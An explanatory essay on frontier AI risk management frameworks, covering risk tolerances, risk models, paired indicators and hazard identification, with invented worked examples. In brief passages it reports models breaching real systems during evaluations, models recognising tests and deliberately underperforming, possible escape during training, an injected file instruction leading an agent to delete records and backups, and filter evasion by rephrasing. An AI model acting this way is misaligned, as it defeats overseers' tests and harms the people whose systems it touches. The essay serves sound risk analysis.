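# Risk management frameworks for frontier AI: what they should specify, and whether they measure what they worry about

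## What is a risk management framework for frontier AI?

A risk management framework for frontier AI is a document in which a company that builds very capable AI models sets out which severe harms it fears they could cause, how it will detect those harms in advance, and how it will respond. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Nearly all frameworks cover models that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and many also cover models that could automate AI research or escape human control. The first frameworks appeared in 2023 as voluntary promises. California now requires the largest developers to publish one, and developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI take on a similar duty.

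### The basic terms

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier AI" for highly capable AI that could have abilities that threaten public safety. In practice, that means each leading company's strongest recent models. One example is Astra, which OpenAI discusses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI believes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

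A hazard is a possible source of harm, and harm is the injury itself. For example, a model that can walk a novice through growing a dangerous virus is a hazard, and deaths in an outbreak are the harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A hypothetical event with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people and one with a 1-in-10 chance of killing 1,000 both come to 100 expected deaths a year. Most people would not treat the two alike, which is a good reason to state probability and severity separately. A safeguard is anything that lowers a risk, such as training a model to refuse questions about weapons, using software to screen conversations for such questions, or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run without restrictions).

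An evaluation is any test of what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and an automatic score. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives two examples from Anthropic's assessment of the biological risk from its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic measured the model's accuracy on a public benchmark called LAB-Bench and ran trials to see how much access to the model helped novices.

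Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do unasked. A model that writes a working attack program on request has shown a capability. If it attacks a real company's computers when its test called only for simulated targets, it may have shown a propensity, though a badly configured test can also lead a model into a real network. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their models breached real systems during evaluations.

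### How older industries manage risk

Makers of medical devices, aircraft and reactors follow a risk management routine that is much older than AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A maker of hospital infusion pumps, for example, plans by deciding what the pump is for, who will use it and how much risk is acceptable, perhaps with a goal such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life". It identifies what could go wrong, such as a nurse misplacing a decimal point. It analyses how likely and how serious each event is, evaluates the result against the goal it set, and reduces any risk that is too high, for instance with software that rejects absurd doses. It then repeats the process, because a fix can create new hazards.

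In the standards, "evaluation" means judging an estimated risk against criteria. AI developers use the word for a test, which belongs to the analysis stage. A developer can therefore run many such tests without ever judging the estimated risk against criteria.

Most of this vocabulary comes from two documents. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, is a general standard for managing any kind of risk in any organisation. ISO/IEC Guide 51 explains how to address safety when writing standards. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas Guide 51 defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people.

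Suppose a developer's objectives are revenue and a lead over its competitors. Under the first definition, a late launch and a lawsuit are risks, but an epidemic is a risk only to the extent that it hurts the company. The company may make public safety one of its objectives, but the definition does not require it to. Under the second definition, all the harm from the epidemic counts, whoever suffers it. The choice of definition also affects which remedies count. An organisation that follows ISO 31000 may transfer a risk to someone else, as with insurance, or simply accept it. In their 2026 paper, Ziosi and colleagues exclude both options because neither reduces the harm.

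In 2025, Ziosi and colleagues compared five of the longest-standing frameworks with the international standards. They found that developers often left implicit how they defined risk, why they chose particular thresholds, and how a test result translates into likelihood and severity. The standards themselves tend to be abstract, and most of the ones specific to AI predate general-purpose models.

### Where the frameworks came from

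The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, which published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023. METR defined such a policy as a statement of how much AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. A good policy would also cover how to test for warning signs, whether the developer is ready to pause if its protections fall behind, and how outsiders could check that it follows the policy. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought the worry premature, since development would stop only if tests showed that the danger was real. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer these policies as a substitute for regulation.

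Anthropic had published its first policy a week earlier, on 19 September, and credited the Alignment Research Center (the "ARC" in METR's old name) with the original suggestion. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework late in the year. According to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company limited deployment or further development according to a model's level of risk and set up a Safety Advisory Group to oversee the decisions.

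The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

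By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. That left eight of the twenty signatories without one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the companies that had signed but not published one.

### If a capability appears, a safeguard is due

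In most frameworks, the developer names a capability in advance and commits to a safeguard that must be in place once a model has it. METR's original proposal uses biological weapons as an example. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, the developer would have to ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help from the model, and that security was tight enough that nobody could steal the weights and run the model without restrictions. If it could not keep users from getting that help, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to protect the weights as best it could and stop building further models with that capability until its security was good enough.

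This form is attractive because people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, adds that a developer need not adopt heavy safeguards years too early and has less excuse for adopting them too late. Not all twelve frameworks follow this form fully. By METR's count, nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

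OpenAI applied the rule in 2026. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model at the "Critical" level during development, before release is considered. In August the company judged that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Axios reported that OpenAI then paused some of its work, and that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research workloads stayed on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. By then, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company had also begun to rewrite the framework. This is a little awkward, because the framework was meant to settle in advance what happens at the Critical level, yet it needed rewriting when a model seemed to reach it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)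 described a safety review before a model passes from research to internal use and another before public release. The company also takes the position there that frontier training should happen without live internet access.

Anthropic has moved away from a strict conditional commitment. *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023) committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others go on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. METR foresaw this problem in 2023 and proposed an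 escape clause, on the condition that a developer using it tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

### Why some developers keep two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic each now publish a second framework, written for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) released its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to cover its duties under Californian and European rules, and said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the Californian law, shortly before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be.

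This is partly because the law and the companies mean different things by catastrophe. In OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In Anthropic's voluntary policy, catastrophe means threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's legal document also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which is not among the three areas its Preparedness Framework tracks. Keeping two documents also lets a company revise its own policy as it learns, without having to revise the legal one.

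The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework is a weaker alternative to its main policy, with no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Californian law does seem to give developers an incentive to promise less. It obliges them to comply with the framework they publish under the statute, so a regulator could enforce every ambitious promise in it. Anthropic instead sees the law as a guarantee that developers cannot quietly drop their commitments once models become more capable or competition grows.

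### Why AI is harder than aviation or nuclear power

A nuclear engineer can often estimate the chance of a failure from records of how often similar components have failed. Nobody has such records for catastrophes caused by AI. The Frontier Model Forum says that estimates in this field are mostly qualitative, and that the numbers that do exist often come from experts' judgement. A general-purpose model also has an open-ended number of uses, whereas a reactor has one purpose, and the knowledge of biology that helps the model with drug discovery may also help with a weapon. Aviation safety deals mainly with unintended failures, whereas an AI developer has to plan for users who are trying to cause harm.

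Frontier AI frameworks also change quickly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. New models can have abilities that nobody designed into them. In a statement for Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously gain a dangerous power, such as supersonic speed.

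The last difficulty, which has no real counterpart in older engineering, is that an AI model may be able to recognise a test and change its behaviour. Anthropic gives this as a reason it cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its own standard for misaligned systems (roughly, models that pursue goals their developers did not intend). OpenAI places the first signs of this ability in the lowest of its three tiers for loss of control, where a model can understand that it is being evaluated if prompted and may subtly underperform when told to.

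Developers mostly measure stand-ins for the risks they worry about. OpenAI describes its tests before deployment as proxies for whether a model has reached a new level of risk, and says that some of them can help rule a level out but cannot establish that a model has reached it. METR's whole proposal depended on evaluations being accurate enough, and METR was not sure that anyone could build tests that catch early warnings without constant false alarms. A company could follow its framework exactly and still measure something that has little to do with the harm it set out to prevent.

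## What should a framework specify?

A developer that measures stand-ins for risk needs a way to connect them to the harm it wants to prevent. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for this, much of it borrowed from aviation and nuclear power. The developer first states how much risk it will accept. It then works out step by step how a model could cause the harm, and chooses separate measurements for how dangerous the model is and how well the safeguards work. It decides in advance how good the safeguards must be at each level of danger, puts a named person in charge of each risk, and stops development if the safeguards are not good enough.

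To illustrate the procedure, suppose a developer worries that its model will help criminal groups carry out cyberattacks that each cause a billion dollars of damage. All the numbers in this example are invented.

### Stating a risk tolerance

A developer must state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, before it tests the model. Campos and colleagues prefer a tolerance that gives a probability and a severity over a period of time, such as a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. If the developer cannot quantify the severity, they allow it to describe the event and give a probability. One of their examples is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

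The developer in the example accepts at most 0.001 added billion-dollar incidents a year, or one every thousand years on average. The limit applies only to added incidents because criminals already attack companies without AI.

Aviation has had a tolerance of this kind for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The regulator sets this limit, and manufacturers have to meet it. Campos and colleagues think regulators should also set the tolerance for AI, through a democratically legitimate process, because it represents the risk society is willing to bear. When they wrote in early 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set one. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to set their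 own, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

If a company does not state how much risk it will tolerate, outsiders can list its safeguards but cannot check whether the remaining risk is within its limit. Campos and colleagues also worry that the risk could then keep rising as models improve and the safeguards fall behind.

### Building a risk model

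A risk model is a step-by-step account of how a hazard leads to harm, with an estimate for each step where possible. Nuclear engineers build theirs from diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follows the possible consequences. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backward to its possible causes.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) models the risk from deliberate misuse by multiplying four quantities: the number of people or groups who attempt the attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It usually breaks the probability of success down by stage, because an attacker has to get through several, such as entering a network and then running malicious code on it.

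In the example, 200 criminal groups are capable of trying the attack, and 5% of them try it once in a given year, which makes 10 attempts. Each attempt has four stages, and a group without AI has a 10% chance of getting through each one, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. Ten attempts therefore give 0.001 incidents a year without the model.

Suppose the model multiplies the probability of success by u. The expected number of incidents becomes 0.001 × u, so the added risk is 0.001 × (u − 1).

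Writing out the stages is useful because small improvements multiply. A model that raises one stage from 0.1 to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged has a u of 5. A model that raises all four stages from 0.1 to 0.15 has about the same u, since 1.5 to the fourth power is about 5. A developer that tested each skill separately might find nothing alarming about the second model. One reason Murray and colleagues give for building risk models is that a capability that is tolerable alone may not be tolerable in combination with others.

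No developer can model every route to harm. Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and method from existing lists and arrived at 560 possible cyberattack scenarios. In a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine scenarios, favouring attacks that have been common in the past. They argue that wholly new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That argument seems weaker the further ahead a developer has to plan.

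When a developer does not publish its risk model, outsiders cannot check why it set a threshold where it did, or whether it overlooked an obvious route to the harm. Some developers may have no such model to publish. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

A risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works, such as the share of attackers who fail to get help from the model. The literature calls them key risk indicators (KRIs) and key control indicators (KCIs). Campos and colleagues want developers to set thresholds for them in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its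 own.

The risk model supplies the values. The developer in the example accepts 0.001 added incidents a year. The added risk is 0.001 × (u − 1), so the developer can release the model without safeguards if u is at most 2. If the measured u is 5, the added risk is 0.004, and safeguards must remove at least 75% of it to reach 0.001.

Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. If the best available safeguards can remove only half of the added risk, the tolerance allows a u of up to 3, and the developer should not build anything more capable. Campos and colleagues think frontier AI developers are usually in this position. Few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so developers can mainly vary how capable their models become.

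The threshold of 2 also assumes that the developer can use its whole tolerance for this one kind of attack. Campos and colleagues compare a tolerance to a budget that the developer divides among different capabilities. If the limit of 0.001 has to cover all cyberattacks, and the developer allots a tenth of it to this kind, the threshold for u falls from 2 to 1.1.

A developer cannot measure u directly. Murray and colleagues estimate it by showing experts a benchmark task and asking, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to develop a certain piece of malware if that were the hardest coding task the model could solve. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve from benchmark score to probability of success. The developer can then use the score at which u reaches 2 as the threshold. This works only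 if success on the benchmark is related to success in a real attack.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example that pairs a capability threshold with a required safeguard. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a benchmark of tasks from hacking competitions, the developer must secure the model's weights to level 3 on a published scale to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. They add that such links are hard to establish with current methods.

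They describe three kinds of control indicator:

- Containment indicators show how well the developer controls access to the model itself. Where no continuous measurement is possible, a security level can serve instead, provided that outsiders audit it.
- Deployment indicators show how hard it is to misuse the model once people can use it. A developer might count how many conversations a month get past its restrictions.
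- Assurance indicators are for models that could do serious harm if they tried, for which the developer needs positive evidence that they will not. One candidate is the percentage of a model's internal components whose workings researchers can explain accurately. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that gave strong assurance of this kind, so Campos and colleagues ask developers for a credible plan to develop one.

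A control indicator can mislead even when the arithmetic behind it is right. In the example, the developer could remove 75% of the added risk by keeping three quarters of the groups from getting any help. Suppose it instead builds a filter that stops 75% of harmful requests. A group that can try five phrasings of its request, each with a 25% chance of success, gets through about 76% of the time. The filter would then remove only about a quarter of the added risk, leaving about three times what the developer tolerates, even though the control indicator would still be at 75%.

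If a framework sets no threshold for its risk indicators, outsiders cannot tell whether it is time to act. If it sets none for its control indicators, they can see that safeguards exist but not whether the safeguards are strong enough. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues raise this second problem about current practice in general, arguing that developers cannot say how much their safeguards reduce the risk because they do not measure the risk itself.

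### What no test of the model can show

The developer has assumed that 10 groups try the attack each year. If the true number is 100, with or without the model, there would be 0.01 incidents a year without the model, and at a u of 5 the model would add 0.04. The safeguards would have to remove 97.5% of the added risk instead of 75%. The threshold value of u for releasing the model without safeguards would fall from 2 to 1.1.

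The model could also attract the extra groups itself, because the attack now looks easier. Safeguards would then need to be slightly stronger still.

| Groups that try without the model | Groups that try with the model | Added incidents a year at u = 5 | Share the safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.004 | 75% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.04 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.049 | 98% |

If the model attracts the extra groups, it can be too dangerous even if it doesn't make any single attempt more likely to succeed. When u is 1, a hundred attempts produce 0.01 incidents a year, up from 0.001. That increase of 0.009 is nine times the tolerance, yet the model would pass any test of whether it makes attackers more skilled.

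The model and its test scores are the same in every row of the table. The right threshold depends on how many people would try, how often, and how much damage they would do. A developer cannot learn these things by testing the model, however good the tests are.

The cyber study suggests that these are also the quantities experts know least about. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts and asked the nine who agreed to take part about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The experts made estimates, discussed them, and revised them. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the probability that a given stage of an attack succeeds. The disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

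Murray and colleagues point out that part of this may be an artefact, because a probability cannot exceed 1 while a number of attackers has no upper limit. But they saw a similar pattern when they asked a language model to play five different experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, whereas its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the model's.

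The published method does not yet deal with the last row of the table. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people are likely to try an attack as its chance of success rises, but they leave this link out of the model for computational reasons. They also warn that their method probably underestimates the total damage when a few rare attacks cause most of it, and they advise modelling such extreme cases separately.

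Developers can look for evidence outside the model. Campos and colleagues recommend external risk indicators, such as growth in criminals' use of language models. After release, a developer can also search its own usage logs for real incidents. If the developer in the example learned that 100 groups were trying the attack, it would have to tighten its safeguards at once, even though its model had not changed.

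### Leaving a safety margin

A safety margin is the distance between the point where a developer acts and the point where it believes the risk would become unacceptable. The developer in the example believes that a u above 2 is too dangerous without safeguards. Waiting for a measurement of 2 would be reckless, since the true value may be higher than the measured one.

Tests may understate a model's abilities, either because testers failed to elicit everything it can do or because it deliberately underperformed. Such an error lowers every risk estimate at once. Murray and colleagues think that if a developer explicitly included the probability of this error in the risk model, it would matter more than any other single number. Campos and colleagues ask for tests that aim to find an upper bound on a model's abilities, with testers making at least as much effort as a real attacker would.

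If the developer thinks its tests might show only three quarters of the true u, it should act when they show 1.5, because the true value could be 2. If it also thinks that 20 groups might try the attack instead of 10, the highest tolerable value of u falls to 1.5, which would appear in the tests as about 1.1.

At that point the margin leaves almost no room for any increase in attackers' success. A u of 1.1 means that attackers succeed 10% more often, and few trials could distinguish that from no effect. The developer would do better to learn more about the number of groups, or to install the safeguards without waiting for a test to show that they are needed.

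The safeguards need a margin too. At a u of 5 they must remove 75% of the added risk, but the developer could aim for 90%. It would then stay within its tolerance even if 25 groups tried the attack, but with 100 groups it would exceed it fourfold. A margin protects against errors of roughly the size the developer allowed for when choosing it. The experts in the cyber study disagreed most about the quantities that would need a margin.

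### Choosing safeguards in advance

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run begins. A developer can set its tolerance, build its risk models and fix its thresholds without the finished model. It can also predict which thresholds the model is likely to cross by using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. During training, the developer then has to measure the risk indicators, check the safeguards and search for unforeseen dangers.

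Starting early matters partly because some safeguards take a long time to build, especially strong security for model weights. Also, if a team waits until a week before launch to discuss how strong a filter should be, it will feel some commercial pressure to accept the filter it already has.

Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat their evaluations after set increases in computing power, and also at fixed intervals, because new tools and better prompts can make a model more capable without further training. Some dangers could arise before release. For instance, a model might escape control during training, so safeguards against that have to be in place by then.

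If a company chooses its safeguards only after seeing the test results, outsiders cannot check whether it chose them because they are sufficient or because they were ready.

### Naming an owner, and stopping if the safeguards fall short

A risk owner is the person in a company responsible for managing a particular risk. Campos and colleagues want each risk owner to be a senior manager. They also want a chief risk officer who runs the risk management process and challenges the owners' decisions but owns no risks, so that nobody has to criticise their own choices. In their proposal, the board oversees both, and auditors independent of the teams check whether the process works.

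The company keeps a risk register, a continuously updated document with an entry for each risk. Each entry names the risk's owner and gives the level of risk before and after safeguards, the indicators and their thresholds, the current state of the safeguards, and a plan with deadlines. In the example, the entry for billion-dollar cyberattacks would name one manager and show an added risk of 0.004 before safeguards, a target of 0.001 after them, and the latest measurement of how much risk the safeguards remove.

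If nobody owns a risk, outsiders cannot find out who should have acted when a threshold was crossed, and employees may not know either. Campos and colleagues also ask companies to disclose their risks, governance structure and any incidents, because outsiders cannot see an internal risk register.

The procedure must also specify what happens when the safeguards are not good enough. Campos and colleagues argue that a developer that cannot reach the control threshold must put development on hold until it can. Suppose the safeguards in the example remove 60% of the added risk instead of the required 75%. The remaining risk is 0.0016 incidents a year, which is 60% over the tolerance, so the developer would have to pause development even if it were close to a launch.

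Companies have the most reason to avoid this rule, and Anthropic has moved away from a similar one. But without such a rule, a developer can decide later to accept 0.0016, and outsiders have no commitment to check that decision against. A developer worried about less careful competitors could include METR's escape clause in its framework.

### Are the numbers just guesses?

One objection is that nobody knows whether 5% of criminal groups would try such an attack, or whether they would succeed one time in ten thousand. Multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors, so if three of the numbers are each too low by a factor of 3, the result is too low by a factor of 27. A company might also choose its guesses to justify a release it already wants.

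The people who propose these methods largely accept this. Campos and colleagues write that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine scenarios. A language model produced the other estimates, and a single expert checked them for plausibility. SaferAI, a research organisation, led all three studies, so the attempt to apply the method is not an independent test of it.

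Campos and colleagues reply that a company that leaves out the numbers still has a tolerance, because its choice of safeguards implies one. Suppose a company promises only "strong safeguards" in its framework at a u of 5, and the safeguards turn out to remove half of the added risk. The company has then accepted 0.002 added incidents a year if 10 groups try the attack, or 0.02 if 100 groups do. This is true even if nobody did the calculation, but outsiders cannot see what level of risk the company has accepted, and the company never has to defend it.

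Explicit estimates are also easier for critics to correct. Murray and colleagues sent twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert for review, after secretly changing three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. One reviewer in one field is weak evidence, but his objections suggest that the original estimates were not arbitrary. Explicit forecasts are also easier to test, because the year's figures can show that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage was false but probably can't do the same for a forecast of a "significant" rise.

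The reply seems right about disclosure. Two people may argue for a long time over whether safeguards are "strong", but once they see that one assumes 10 groups would try the attack and the other assumes 100, they know what evidence to look for. The reply is less convincing as a case for relying on a single best estimate. A developer that cannot tell whether the number is 10 or 100 could publish the range and plan for 100, which in the example requires safeguards that remove about 98% of the added risk.

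## How are hazards found, and which are left out?

A developer can set a tolerance or threshold only for a hazard it has thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, reviews twelve frameworks. Nine of the companies monitor two to four kinds of hazard, such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. Most do not explain why they chose some hazards and left out others.

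Developers can look for hazards by checking published lists, letting people explore a model without a fixed target, or working out how a particular disaster could happen.

### Lists from the literature

The easiest way to find hazards is to review those that other people have already identified. Researchers maintain catalogues such as the AI Risk Repository, and the MITRE ATLAS matrix lists the tactics that attackers use against AI systems. For each entry, a developer can check whether its own model could cause the harm or be vulnerable to the attack.

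Ziosi and colleagues (2026) repeat a warning from earlier research that a long list can seem complete when it is not. Databases of past AI incidents have a similar weakness. They leave out anything that has not happened yet, and many depend on voluntary reports, so they contain the incidents that attracted attention, which may not be the most likely or the most severe.

Ziosi and colleagues add that many companies concentrate on what a model can do or tends to do, and pay less systematic attention to the setting in which people use it. A model that can write a command to delete a database does little harm in a chat window, but it becomes a hazard when a company gives it the password to the database. A developer that lists only its model's capabilities would miss that hazard.

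### Open-ended red teaming

A red team is a group that attacks a system on behalf of its owner. Developers often give the team a target, such as getting the model to explain how to make a nerve agent. In open-ended red teaming, the team isn't limited to a list of risk categories. A developer might give a virologist, a fraud investigator and a schoolteacher a month with an unrestricted version of the model, then ask each what they found alarming. If a finding fits none of the existing categories, the developer builds a risk model to see whether it could lead to severe harm.

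A small team will usually miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 conversations. A team that holds 2,000 conversations has about a 2% chance of seeing it. After release, a service with 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases a day.

In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's Preparedness team, argued that developers can't anticipate some dangers just by thinking about them, and learn of them only by releasing models carefully and watching what the public does with them. This is probably true of many hazards, but it is a poor way to discover irreversible harms, which frameworks mainly exist to prevent.

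OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called its list of hazards "almost certainly not exhaustive" and committed the company to look continually for "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophe that nobody had yet identified. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes a public competition, held as part of this work, that offered $25,000 in credits to each of up to ten people who proposed the best new ways someone might misuse a model.

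The 2025 version of the framework no longer includes this search. Instead, OpenAI says it reviews its categories periodically or when it learns something significant, drawing on internal research and outside experts. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that this means revising the framework after an unknown danger has become known. According to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian-language article *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team, which had been responsible for the original search, in late July 2026 and divided its work on biological and cyber risks among other teams.

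Other companies promise no more, and Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks between 0% and 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggest that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but no company describes a search designed to find them. The scores cover only what companies promise in their frameworks. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but the reviewers gave no credit for it because they could not tell whether the company was still doing it.

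### Working backward from a disaster

Risk modelling can also uncover hazards, because analysts have to ask what would make each step of a disaster possible. A fault tree is one of the oldest techniques for this. Suppose a company tells an AI agent (a model that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself) to clear old files from its servers, and the disaster analysts are studying is the permanent loss of the company's customer records.

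The analysts first ask what must go wrong for this to happen. In this example, three things must all go wrong, so the analysts join them with an "AND" gate. They then look for the causes of each one. If any of several causes would be enough, they join those with an "OR" gate. With invented probabilities for one year, the tree looks like this:

- The agent tries to delete the records (10%), because of either
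  - a misunderstood request (5%), or
  - an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a file (5%).
- AND an employee approves the deletion without checking it (20%).
- AND the backup does not work (5%).

The analysts add the probabilities at an OR gate, which is nearly exact when the probabilities are small, and multiply them at an AND gate. The chance of losing the records is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or once in a thousand years.

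The multiplication is valid only if the three failures are independent, so the analysts have to look for anything that could cause two of them at once. Suppose they discover that the agent's password also opens the backup. An attacker who can hide one instruction in a file can then tell the agent to delete both copies. That route alone has a probability of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which makes the total risk about ten times higher, although the model is no more capable. No test of the model would have revealed the hazard of the shared password, which the company can remove in an afternoon.

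A fault tree is limited as a way to find hazards because somebody has to name the disaster first. Some techniques instead start with the design and work towards the possible harms. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, engineers apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of the design. For the file-clearing agent, "more" suggests that it might delete more than anyone asked, and "no" suggests that there might be no employee available to approve a deletion at night. The engineers then trace the consequences.

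Ziosi and colleagues caution that engineers developed these methods for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour. The agent in the example has one job and two safeguards, but a general-purpose model has millions of users who give it jobs the developer never hears about, and no diagram could include them all. The methods therefore seem most useful for particular deployments and for disasters a developer already fears.

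### Meta's route from outcome to capability

Meta's framework applies the backward approach to a whole class of models. Meta begins with a catastrophic outcome, describes a threat scenario that would produce it, and then asks which capabilities would make the scenario possible. Stelling and colleagues reproduce one example:

| Step | Meta's example |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic outcome | A model breaks into a large company's network from start to finish without human help, although the company follows best security practice |
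| Threat scenario | The attack chains together several techniques, such as entering the network, gaining wider access and removing sensitive data, in order to demand a ransom or steal trade secrets, at much less than the black-market price |
| Enabling capability | The model reliably solves complex hacking challenges at the level of a professional |

Unlike starting with a list of capabilities, this order lets a reader see why Meta cares about hacking challenges and dispute the reasoning. For instance, someone might object that a hacking challenge has no security staff to notice an intruder and respond.

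Only Meta and xAI publish concrete scenarios or causal pathways of this kind. xAI's framework divides the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. But no company publishes a probability or a severity score for its risk models. Cohere rates harms from "Low" to "Very High" without connecting the ratings to scenarios, and NVIDIA has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability but does not appear to apply it to any scenario. Without such scores, outsiders cannot tell whether a company left out a hazard because it judged the risk small or because it never made an estimate. OpenAI says in its legal framework of May 2026 that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of its four categories, but the framework does not include the estimates.

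### OpenAI's five criteria

Finding a hazard does not oblige a developer to do anything about it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusual in stating a test for which hazards receive full treatment. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
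- **Severe:** the harm could include the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI says its criteria come partly from Meta's framework. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met them. OpenAI tests each major model for these hazards before release and requires safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Five other hazards became "research categories". OpenAI promises to study these threats, work on tests for them, and share summaries of its findings where feasible.

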